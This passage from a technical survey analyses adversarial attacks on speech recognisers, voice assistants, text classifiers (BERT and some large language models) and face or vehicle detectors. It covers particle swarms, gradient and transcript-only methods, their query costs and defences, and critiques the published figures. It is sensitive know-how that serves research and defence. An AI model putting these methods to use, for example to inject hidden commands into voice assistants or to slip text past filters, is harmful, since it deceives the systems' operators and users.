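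The processing between the recording and the network probably matters more. A typical recogniser cuts the recording into short frames, measures the energy of each frame in a series of frequency bands, and turns the result into a short list of features called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The network receives only these features. A change to one sample slightly alters all the features of its frame, but many combinations of changes nearly cancel out in the features. A swarm searching over raw samples probably wastes much of its computation on such combinations.

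Researchers disagreed at first about whether gradients could pass through the feature step. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) considered it non-differentiable, so they used a genetic algorithm. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through it back to the raw samples. The step therefore complicates white-box attacks but does not prevent them.

The other difficulty is the range of possible outputs. A command classifier chooses from a fixed list of perhaps ten words, and a score-based attacker can watch the score of the target word. A speech-to-text system can output any sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length.

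### Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack

DeepSpeech, the open-source speech-to-text system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of audio into 50 frames. For every frame it outputs a probability for each letter, for a space, and for a blank that means "no new letter". A decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many frame sequences $\pi$ reduce to the same phrase $p$, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all of them:

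$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. Suppose there are only two frames, which give "a" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the blank the rest. Three sequences reduce to "a": "a, a" (0.30), "a, blank" (0.30) and "blank, a" (0.20). The phrase "a" therefore has a probability of 0.80. The negative logarithm of this probability is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Engineers use it to train such systems, and an attacker can use it to measure how far a recording is from producing a chosen phrase.

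Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition works like their attack on images, but it uses the CTC loss as the penalty and caps the perturbation's loudness. Each time the program finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap and continues, for up to 5,000 gradient steps. They tested 100 recordings with ten wrong phrases each, and the attack produced the exact phrase every time. A single FGSM step was not enough for a targeted attack, because the loss soon stopped falling in the direction of the step.

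A refined version reduced the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB, but its clips reliably fool only a simplified decoder. Adding faint random noise to the clips or playing them through a loudspeaker destroys the effect. Carlini and Wagner could make clips that withstood added noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand noise and about 15 dB louder to withstand compression.

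### SirenAttack with gradients

SirenAttack's white-box version also attacks DeepSpeech. It uses the swarm to find a rough perturbation, then gradients to refine it. Each particle is a noise signal. Its fitness is the CTC loss of the recording with that noise added, and lower is better. The swarm has 25 particles, and each run lasts up to 30 rounds. The inertia weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during the run, so the particles explore widely at first and settle later.

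If no particle produces the target phrase, the program starts a new run that includes the best one among its starting points. Once the best loss has barely changed over five runs, the program switches to gradient descent, starting from the best particle, to minimise the CTC loss plus a penalty on the size of the noise.

Du and colleagues altered recordings from two speech collections so that a speech recogniser would transcribe them as phone commands such as "read last sms from boss". Every attack succeeded. On recordings from Common Voice, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 18.7 dB and the attacks took 26 minutes on average. Adding noise only where someone was speaking improved these figures to 20.0 dB and 20 minutes.

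Du and colleagues call Carlini and Wagner's attack very inefficient because it needs more than an hour per clip, but it can process ten clips at once on the same model of graphics card, which brings the time down to a few minutes each. Its perturbations were probably quieter too. The −31 dB figure compares peaks while SNR compares average power, so the two can differ by several decibels on one clip, but that difference is likely too small to explain a gap of about 12 dB.

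Du and colleagues also compared SirenAttack with a plain gradient attack. On Common Voice, SirenAttack reached 100% success at iteration 79 and the gradient attack at iteration 94, so they conclude that SirenAttack is more efficient. This follows only if iterations of the two attacks take the same amount of computation, which is almost certainly not the case.

One gradient iteration takes a forward and a backward pass, roughly equivalent to three forward passes, so 94 iterations take about as much computation as 280 forward passes. One round of the swarm takes 25 forward passes, and a full run takes 750. The program must complete five runs before switching to gradient descent, which takes 3,750 forward passes unless a particle hits the target phrase earlier. Du and colleagues don't define an iteration for this comparison, and they give no running time for the gradient attack alone. A graphics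 card can score many particles in parallel, so the gap in time would be smaller than the gap in passes. Still, the figures are no evidence that starting with a swarm saves work when gradients are available.

### The black-box version

Without gradients or the CTC loss, SirenAttack minimises

$$g(x+p_i) = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} O(x+p_i)_j - O(x+p_i)_t,\; \kappa\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is a particle, $O(\cdot)_j$ is the model's confidence in class $j$, $t$ is the target class, and $\kappa$ is 0. This is the Carlini-Wagner penalty with confidences in place of raw scores. Suppose the attacker wants a recording of "yes" to come out as "no". One particle gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.20, a gap of 0.50. Another gives "yes" 0.50, "left" 0.30 and "no" 0.20, a gap of 0.30. Confidence in "no" is the same in both, but the second particle is better because the strongest rival is weaker.

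The restarts work as before, up to 300 runs. This fitness function does not reward quieter noise. The only limit on the noise is that no sample can change by more than 800, about 2.4% of the largest value a 16-bit recording can hold.

Du and colleagues report times instead of query counts, but their settings allow up to 225,000 queries per clip. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) put the number of queries SirenAttack usually needs against speaker recognition at about 7,500, equal to ten full runs.

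In the main test, Du and colleagues took 2,000 one-second recordings of ten command words and tried to make the system classify each recording as each of the nine other words. For speaker recognition, they took 1,000 clips of ten speakers and tried to make the system attribute each clip to each of the nine other speakers.

| Task | Target model | Success rate | Average SNR | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
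| Command words | Small convolutional network | 95.25% | 22.36 dB | 101 s |
| Command words | VGG19 | 88.10% | 18.22 dB | 332 s |
| Command words | DPN-92 | 83.60% | 14.04 dB | 463 s |
| Speakers | ResNet18 | 99.45% | 23.12 dB | 386 s |
| Speakers | VGG19 | 91.65% | 16.33 dB | 376 s |
| Speakers | DPN-92 | 92.80% | 15.51 dB | 565 s |

The small network in the first row was designed to spot keywords. The others are image classifiers that Du and colleagues adapted to read spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. For background sounds, the aim was to make the models classify a threatening sound, such as a gunshot, as a harmless one, such as a dog's bark. The attack succeeded in 80% to 93% of attempts.

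Some changes were much easier in one direction than the other. Turning "yes" into "stop" took 10 iterations, while the reverse took 160. The attack also worked on longer commands, and could turn "restart the phone" into "open the front door". But the model in that test chose among 11 fixed commands, so its task was closer to classifying a single word than to transcribing a sentence.

### How loud the noise is

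The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power, so the noise has $10^{-\text{SNR}/10}$ times the signal's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise has $10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$ times the signal's amplitude.

| SNR | Noise power, relative to signal | Noise amplitude, relative to signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
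| 30 dB | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 22.36 dB | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 14 dB | 4% | 20% |
| 6 dB | 25% | 50% |

Du and colleagues report SNRs of 14 to 22 dB on spoken commands and conclude that the noise is below 3%. In power terms, this is true only above 15.2 dB. At 14 dB, the noise has 4% of the signal's power and a fifth of its amplitude. They also cite a recording-industry standard under which noise is imperceptible only if it is at least 20 dB below the signal. The average SNR meets this standard in three of their 19 combinations of model and dataset for commands and speakers. They argue that the noise can be louder than this without affecting what people hear.

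Du and colleagues asked 200 native English speakers to listen to 20 clean and 20 adversarial clips each and choose the word they heard. The listeners recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the adversarial ones, and never chose the attacker's word. This is good evidence that the clips kept their meaning, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice the noise, since 38.5% of participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. Most of these people blamed the equipment or something else instead of the recording. Du and colleagues don't report how many found the clean clips noisy. All the adversarial clips came from the attack on the small network, where the noise averaged 22 dB below the signal, so the test provides little evidence about the clips at 14 dB.

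### Comparison with the genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues had attacked the same kind of small command network two years earlier. Their genetic algorithm works on recordings much as GenAttack does on images. It succeeded in 87% of 4,500 targeted attempts within 500 rounds, in a median time of 37 seconds. In a listening test, 23 people gave the original word for 89% of the adversarial clips and the attacker's word for 0.6%.

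SirenAttack's success rate of 95.25% was higher than the genetic algorithm's 87%, but it was allowed louder noise. The genetic algorithm changed only the lowest eight bits of each sample, a change of at most 255, whereas SirenAttack could change a sample by up to 800. When Du and colleagues varied this bound with a maximum of 100 runs, SirenAttack succeeded on 82% of clips at a bound of 100 and 90% at a bound of 1,000. The genetic algorithm's 87% at 255 falls between these. The two groups also used different hardware and different trained versions of the network, so these results don't show which search is better.

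### Transfer to commercial services

Du and colleagues sent 500 adversarial clips made against VGG19 to six other recognisers. They did this instead of running the swarm against commercial speech-to-text services, because those services returned only a transcript.

Google returned the attacker's word for 10.0% of clips, Houndify for 12.8%, Microsoft's Bing service for 14.0%, IBM for 20.4% and Wit.ai for 21.2%. Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser, returned it for 39.6%. Even these rates may be too high, because the published successes include "yeah" when the target was "yes" and "alright" when it was "right". Others, such as "go" heard as "no", are confusions that a recogniser might make on any noisy one-second clip. Du and colleagues give no error rates for clean clips or for clips with random noise of the same loudness, so their results don't show how much of the transfer is due to the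 attack.

### Three defences

Du and colleagues tried three defences against the black-box attack. One was adversarial training, which added about 1,000 adversarial clips to between 10,000 and 33,000 ordinary ones. Another was a moving average, which replaces each sample with the mean of its neighbours. The table compares the attack's success rates against these defences with those in the main experiment.

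| | Command words | Longer commands | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | Small network | VGG19 | ResNet18 |
| No defence | 95.25% | 93.75% | 99.45% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| Moving average | 20.6% | 4.9% | 28.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. The third defence, reducing the sampling rate to 80% of the original, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%. In this test, Du and colleagues counted a clip as defended if the model no longer answered with the attacker's word, so the model may still have misidentified some of the defended clips. They don't report how the moving average affected accuracy on clean speech.

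The attacker did not adapt to any of these defences. The filters were tested on clips made for a system without filters, and adversarial training seems to have been tested on clips from the same attack that supplied its training data. Du and colleagues acknowledge that changing the attack settings might get past the retrained model. A filter should be even easier to get past for an attacker who can query the defended system, because the swarm needs only the output scores and can search through the filter just as it searches through the feature step. How far the success rate would recover is unknown, but adaptive tests have often shown defences to be much weaker than they appeared in tests of this kind.

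### Occam: searching with only a transcript

A service that returns only a transcript gives a swarm like SirenAttack's nothing to climb. Occam, the attack that Zheng and colleagues designed for this case, starts from a clip that already produces the target transcript and makes it more like the original recording, much as the Boundary Attack does with images. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if the service returns the target transcript} \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

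where $D$ is the distance from the original $x$. The search runs as follows.

1. A text-to-speech service reads out the target command. The result has the right transcript but sounds nothing like the original.
2. A binary search of 15 queries between this clip and the original finds a mixture close to the point where the transcript changes.
3. The program divides the samples into groups. Taking one group at a time, it tries 30 random changes that lean towards the original, and leaves all the other samples at their best values so far.
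4. It keeps a change if the whole clip is now closer to the original and the service still returns the target transcript. After the last group, it goes back to step 2.

Within each group, the program uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that makes larger random changes to samples where earlier changes have worked. It also biases each change towards the original, multiplying the strength of this bias by 1.5 after a success and dividing it by the fourth root of 1.5 after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the bias settles at a strength where about one attempt in five works.

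CMA-ES works poorly on tens of thousands of coordinates at once, so Occam splits them into groups. It always evaluates a group's new values by inserting them into a complete clip with the best values of the other groups. Since nobody knows in advance which samples belong together, the program switches between several ways of grouping them, including by position in time and at random, favouring those that have recently worked best. It also tests whether half or twice as many groups would work better.

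Zheng and colleagues attacked the speech-to-text services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek with ten recordings each, using 10,000 queries per clip on Google and 30,000 on the others. Occam and the five other transcript-only attacks they tried all succeeded every time, because starting from a clip that already has the target transcript guarantees success. The useful measure is therefore how much noise remains. Occam's average SNR was 14.4 dB, against 8.5 dB for the Boundary Attack and 7.1 dB for CMA-ES without splitting the problem. Splitting thus cut the noise power from about 19% of the signal's to under 4%. For untargeted attacks, 200 queries were enough for SNRs of 29 to 40 dB, and splitting made little difference.

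The remaining noise at 14 dB is easy to hear. Zheng and colleagues played Occam clips of different loudness to 30 volunteers. At 14 dB, listeners said the clip sounded normal in 28% of their answers, that it was noisy in 35% and that someone was talking in it in 37%, although they could make out most of the command only 7% of the time. At 6 dB, they said someone was talking in 95% of their answers. Occam did somewhat better in a separate listening test, but each clip in that test had taken 200,000 queries.

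Simple audio processing can also weaken or stop the attack when the attacker hasn't planned for it. Replacing each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours reduced Occam's success rate from 100% to 20%. Lowering the sampling rate to 12,000 samples a second and then raising it again stopped the attack completely, though Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew the sampling rates could compensate.

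Their second attack, NI-Occam, sends no queries. It uses the gradients of a surrogate model to blend a command into music, and relies on the resulting clip also fooling the target system. When the clips were played from a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres away, with up to three attempts per clip, the attack worked in 26 of 50 tests on Siri, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and two other assistants. The average SNR was 9.7 dB. In a noisy café at 50 centimetres, the success rate on Siri and Echo fell to 20%.

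### Black-box attacks on speech in 2025 and 2026

Transcript-only attacks have become much quieter when the attacker accepts any error. *A Black-Box Speech Adversarial Attack Method Based on Enhanced Neural Predictors* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict how far a recording must move in a given direction before its transcript changes. The attack uses this network's gradients to choose promising directions, and queries the recogniser only to check them. It succeeded on 96.9% of clips at an SNR of 32.5 dB, while SirenAttack managed 91.4% at 27.4 dB in the same comparison. Perturbations of 0.01 took 539 queries and perturbations of 0.001 took 4,374, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Typical results were "whale" for "well" and "this" for "his", which shows that the recogniser is fragile but that the attacker has little control over the errors.

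When an attacker can see a speaker recognition system's scores, estimating the gradient seems to work better than using a particle swarm. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) introduced FakeBob, which estimates the gradient from the scores, and compared it with a PSO attack adapted from work on faces. The swarm failed on every voice whose initial score for the target speaker was −0.5 or lower, while FakeBob worked regardless of the initial score. SirenAttack's high success rates against speaker recognition models don't contradict this, because those models had to name one of ten people. A verification system can reject everyone, so the attacker has to raise a score past a threshold.

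*A fast gray-box adversarial example generation algorithm based on FakeBob* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) modifies FakeBob to reuse each gradient estimate until the score stops rising fast enough. The modified attack reached 99.2% targeted success with about 26% fewer queries than the original. Most such attacks choose each query based on the last answer, but *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) explores impersonation with non-adaptive queries, which the attacker can fix in advance.

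*ALIF* (2024) still uses a particle swarm, but it searches over changes to a text-to-speech model's internal representation of a sentence instead of over raw audio samples. Each particle is one such change. The model turns the altered representation into sound, an online speech service transcribes it, and the swarm updates the particles over ten rounds. Every candidate is therefore synthetic speech, and the search involves far fewer coordinates.

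Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, 2026) blend the representations of individual speech sounds in a similar model. They report 98% success without gradients and less distortion than the attacks they compared it with, and listeners confirmed that the audio sounded better. Blending speech sounds could change the words, so listening tests matter more here than for an attack that adds faint noise. Other researchers train a generator to produce the perturbation, so no search is needed at the time of attack.

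Attacks that transfer without queries remain much weaker than white-box attacks, at least when they use a single surrogate model. *Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) cuts the sound into pieces, shuffles them and combines the gradients from several shuffled versions, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one recording. The attack is untargeted, and its bound of 0.03 on the same 0-to-1 scale is close to SirenAttack's.

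The shuffling attack raised the word error rate of the surrogate speech recogniser from 2% to 170% (the rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may add words). On two other recognisers, it raised the rate from 2% and 3% to about 25%, while a standard repeated-gradient attack reached only 12% and 16%. Shuffling therefore helped a good deal, but the attack was still much weaker on these recognisers than on the surrogate. In keyword spotting, the attack succeeded on every clip against the surrogate and on 56% and 59% of clips against the other two models.

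*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a transfer attack that changes the features a pretrained speech network extracts from a recording, rather than the raw samples. It then rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, a network that turns such features back into audio. The attacker has full access to a public surrogate model, does not query the target model while making the clip, and aims only to raise the target's error rate.

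## Particle swarms that choose replacement words

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness or a sound sample by any small amount, but can only replace a word with another word. Text classifiers convert each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, and the nearest real word may be in another direction or mean something else.

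Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, treat the attack as a choice among a limited number of sentences and use a particle swarm to search them. Their attack fooled a sentiment classifier on 91% of sentences from film reviews. But people gave the original label to only 72% of the successful examples, and later comparisons suggest that the list of permitted replacement words matters more than the swarm.

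### Words that share units of meaning

The attack first lists the permitted replacements for each content word, such as a noun, verb or adjective, then searches the combinations. The lists come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Each sense of a word has a set of sememes. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

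On the film-review sentences, the sememe method gives about 11 candidates per word. Two earlier methods give about three each. One uses synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and the other uses words with nearby embeddings that a language model accepts in the context. For "pie" in one review, WordNet gives no candidates and the sememe method gives more than 60, including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate", which are clearly not synonyms. Replacing "pie" with "ham" probably doesn't affect whether the review is favourable, but it changes what the review says happens in the film.

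### A swarm of sentences

Each particle is a whole sentence, and each word is one coordinate. A particle's fitness is the target model's confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants, so the attack is score-based. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels an invented review, "A gentle story with lovely songs", as favourable, and four of the review's words have three candidates each.

| Original | gentle | story | lovely | songs |
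| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate 1 | mild | tale | sweet | tunes |
| Candidate 2 | soft | plot | pretty | melodies |
| Candidate 3 | tender | narrative | charming | numbers |

Counting the original word, each of the four places has four options, which makes $4^4 = 256$ sentences, few enough for an attacker to try them all. With eight replaceable words and 11 candidates for each, there would be $12^8$, or about 430 million.

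Every particle starts as the original sentence with one random word replaced. The standard rule adds the velocity to the position, which makes no sense for words. Here the velocity instead sets the probability that the particle copies a word from its own best sentence or from the swarm's best. For the word in place $d$, the new velocity is

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\big[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\big]$$

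where $x_d$ is the current word, $p_d$ the word in the particle's own best sentence, $g_d$ the word in the swarm's best, and $\omega$ the inertia weight. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$, turns the velocity into a probability.

In the published equation, $I$ is 1 when the two words match and −1 when they differ. This looks like a sign error, because it makes copying less likely when the words differ, which is the only time copying changes anything. The open-source library TextAttack reverses the sign in its version of the search, and so does the example below.

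The inertia weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. Suppose all the old velocities are zero.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current sentence | mild | story | lovely | songs |
| Particle's own best | mild | tale | lovely | tunes |
| Swarm's best | mild | tale | sweet | songs |
| New velocity | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of copying | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

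The particle may now move twice, first towards its own best and then towards the swarm's best. Over the run, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so both are 0.5 here. Suppose the particle makes both moves. In the first, it has a 73% chance of copying "tale" and a 50% chance of copying "tunes", and it copies both. In the second, it copies "sweet" but doesn't go back to "songs". The result is "A mild tale with sweet tunes", which differs from both best sentences. With the published signs, the chance of copying "tale" would have been only 27%, even though both best sentences use it.

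Last comes mutation, which replaces one more word and so brings in words that neither best sentence has. Its probability is

$$P_m = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\,\frac{E}{D}\Big)$$

where $E$ is the number of words that differ from the original and $D$ is the length of the sentence. For this six-word review it is 67% after one change and zero after three, so the new sentence, with four changes, does not mutate. The program then queries the target model again and stops if any particle gets the wrong label.

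Zang and colleagues used 60 particles and at most 20 rounds. They threw out any result with more than 25% of its words changed, so the example above would not have counted.

### Results against the genetic and greedy attacks

Zang and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions) and BERT (a larger pretrained language model). They used 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. IMDB contains long film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews. In SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

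One baseline was Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm for text, which replaces words with others that have nearby embeddings. The other was a greedy attack that replaces the most influential words first, using WordNet synonyms. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target model | Dataset | Swarm with sememes | Genetic | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | 100.0% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
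| BiLSTM | SST-2 | 93.8% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM | SNLI | 73.4% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| BERT | IMDB | 98.7% | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| BERT | SST-2 | 91.2% | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| BERT | SNLI | 78.9% | 44.3% | 52.7% |

The swarm attack also changed fewer words in almost every case. Against BERT on SST-2, it changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 10.4% for the genetic attack and 8.5% for the greedy one. On IMDB, the figures were 3.7%, 7.4% and 4.5%.

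These attacks differ in both their word lists and their searches, so Zang and colleagues also tried other combinations of the two. When all the searches used WordNet synonyms, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points, or 5.4 on average. Giving the swarm sememes instead of synonyms added another 9.4 points on average. The two searches can't be compared using sememes, because all six figures for the genetic algorithm with sememes are identical to the six for the swarm with nearby embeddings, and one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

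The human check covered only SST-2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the sentiment of samples of 200 adversarial sentences, and an attack counted as valid if they still chose the original label. For attacks on BERT, 72.0% of the swarm's sentences were valid, as were 74.5% of the genetic algorithm's and 66.5% of the greedy attack's. Workers chose the original label for 90.0% of unaltered sentences. The attacks did not differ significantly from each other, but each scored significantly lower than the unaltered sentences.

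In about 28% of the swarm's successes against BERT, the people no longer agreed with the original label either, so those sentences are not adversarial examples. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its successes where people still agreed with the original label gives a valid success rate of roughly 66% for the swarm, 49% for the genetic algorithm and 43% for the greedy attack. The swarm still leads, but its 91% success rate considerably overstates how often it produces valid adversarial examples.

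Zang and colleagues also showed that loosening an attack's limits on word choice can inflate its success rate. When they did this to the genetic attack, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The valid success rate therefore fell from about 49% to 47%, so the whole apparent gain came from invalid sentences.

Adversarial training made the model only slightly more robust. Zang and colleagues added 692 of the swarm's examples to the BiLSTM's SST-2 training data, an increase of 10%, and ran the attack again on the retrained model. The attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 90.9%, or to 89.5% when they used only examples they had checked by hand for validity.

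### What the swarm gains and what it costs

Zang and colleagues compared the swarm with the genetic algorithm at equal numbers of rounds and particles, but a round of the swarm can take many more queries. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) counted the queries and kept the word lists and constraints fixed while changing the search. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network, with three word lists, one of them from HowNet. The results for BERT with the HowNet list are below. Yelp contains fairly long customer reviews, and MR contains short film reviews.

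| Search | Yelp success | Yelp queries | MR success | MR queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance ranking | 91.9% | 364 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Weighted importance ranking | 95.1% | 1,300 | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

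Importance ranking deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's score changes, then replaces the words in order of that change, using the best candidate for each. The weighted version also factors in how much each word's best replacement would help, and Zang and colleagues' greedy baseline used this version. Greedy search tries every replacement in every position, keeps the best resulting sentence, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best sentences.

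Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and word list, the swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's, but the swarm needed about 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out. Nearly all the gain came from the long Yelp reviews, where the difference reached 7.6 points in one case. On short texts, it ranged from −0.7 to 1.2 points. The swarm also changed more of the text. On Yelp, with BERT and the HowNet list, it changed 6.1% of the words, compared with 2.4% for beam search.

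Many of the swarm's queries come from mutation. In this implementation, the program tries every candidate word in every replaceable position and favours the replacements that help most, so mutation is only partly random. In the example with four replaceable words, this takes up to 12 queries per particle, or 720 for a swarm of 60, to search a space of 256 sentences.

Yoo and colleagues still recommend beam search or a particle swarm when the number of queries doesn't matter. An attacker who needs to limit queries would do better with importance ranking on long texts and beam search on short ones.

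The choice of word list made far more difference than the search method. Against BERT on MR, the swarm succeeded on 21.8% of texts when replacements came from nearby embeddings, 65.4% when they came from WordNet and 82.4% when they came from HowNet. With nearby embeddings, every search method that Yoo and colleagues tried succeeded on between 17.0% and 21.8% of texts, including one that replaced words in random order. Part of the difference between lists arose because only the replacements from nearby embeddings had to pass a strict similarity test for each word.

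### Changes to meaning and grammar

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined the output of the genetic attack and of TextFooler, a greedy attack that also chooses replacement words with nearby embeddings. They asked people whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 3 meant "not sure". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's than in the originals.

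Some successful attacks are hard to count as model errors. In one, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its answer from positive to negative. A sensible reader might also judge the new wording to be negative.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people, on average, agreed or very nearly agreed that the changed text kept its meaning, and they rejected any change that added a grammatical error. Across five datasets, the success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, including a drop from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. A more thorough search recovered very little of this loss. Under the same rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR texts and used an average of 4,432 queries, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

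The strict figures probably understate how many good adversarial sentences exist, because automatic similarity limits also reject acceptable replacements. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised the success rate on MR back to 52.9%, though many of the extra sentences were presumably bad.

Morris and colleagues applied a stricter standard than Zang and colleagues, though they did not test sememes or a swarm. Replacing "pie" with "ham" keeps the sentiment label but changes the meaning. That may be good enough for testing a sentiment classifier, but a spammer who wants to get a particular message past a filter needs to preserve its meaning. If replacements must preserve meaning, the swarm attack's valid success rate is probably well below 66%.

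### Newer word-substitution attacks

Later swarm attacks keep the basic design. TextAttack includes a variant called LEAP, which adapts the inertia weight to each particle's fitness and always makes the most helpful mutation. It also scales the copying probabilities so that a particle copies about one word per move. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the discrete swarm to choose replacement words that a reader can link to the originals through a short chain of associations.

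Genetic algorithms are also still in use. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) use one in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* to choose replacements that fit the surrounding words. Their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, while an earlier attack called BAE reduced it to 36.5%. The new attack changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE, and used about twice as many queries. It was much weaker on news articles, where BERT's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

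Singh and colleagues did not restrict replacements by similarity or part of speech, and they report no human check. Their published examples include "per" for "the" and "whopping" for "dramatic". Given TextFooler's results under stricter rules, a good part of the advantage over BAE may come from sentences that a person would reject. BERT dates from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

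A large language model used as a classifier often returns only its answer, without a score. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) therefore prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the reply to guide the word substitutions. Two of the attacks it compares itself with are decision-based and, like the Boundary Attack, start from a heavily altered text and work back towards the original. A third just prompts the model to replace words with synonyms and checks whether it misclassifies the result, making up to twenty attempts.

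*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) uses a greedy search to attack large language models. BERT ranks the candidate replacements for each word, and the search picks safer or bolder ones depending on how similar the altered text is to the original.

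## Particle swarms that design glasses, patches and logos

An attacker who wants to fool a camera usually can't edit its images, but can put something in front of it, such as a pair of glasses, a patch on a jacket or a logo. Researchers have used particle swarms to design all three. The designs often worked, and some took only a few dozen queries to find, but most of the successes were in edited photographs. The best-known object of this kind, a pair of printed eyeglass frames, was designed using gradients, not a swarm.

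### Why a few dozen numbers suffice

AdversarialPSO had to search thousands of coordinates even for a small photograph. A patch with a simple shape and a few colours can be described with perhaps 20 numbers, few enough for a swarm of 20 or 30 particles to search. If the numbers can only describe smooth shapes and plain colours, every candidate is something a person could plausibly make or wear. PSO can also handle steps that have no useful gradient, such as switching part of a pattern on or off.

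*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) presents TOUAP, an attack that uses PSO to design a patch that hides vehicles from both visible-light and infrared detectors. The patch is an eight-cornered polygon showing part of an 18 × 18 grid of coloured squares, which takes 988 numbers to describe. In edited images, it succeeded on 98.17% of vehicles. A single-colour version, which takes only 19 numbers, succeeded on 90.00%.

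The swarm may have contributed little to TOUAP's success. TOUAP has 100 particles, but an attack took only 43 queries on average, so most attacks must have succeeded with a randomly drawn patch of this kind, before the particles made their first move.

### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) used a particle swarm to attack Face++, a commercial face recognition service. They trained the service to recognise ten people, then searched for colours for glasses frames that would make it mistake one of them for another. For each image, Face++ returned only the three most likely people, with a confidence score for each, so the scores can't guide the swarm towards a target who isn't among those three.

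While the target is on the list, the swarm minimises

$$f(x) = \text{rank} \cdot \frac{\text{score of the top person}}{\text{score of the target}}$$

If the target is third with a score of 10 and the leader has 60, the value is 3 × 60/10 = 18. It falls to 3.3 if the target rises to second with 30 against the leader's 50, and to 1 if the target comes first. If the target is missing from the list, the value is fixed at 50.

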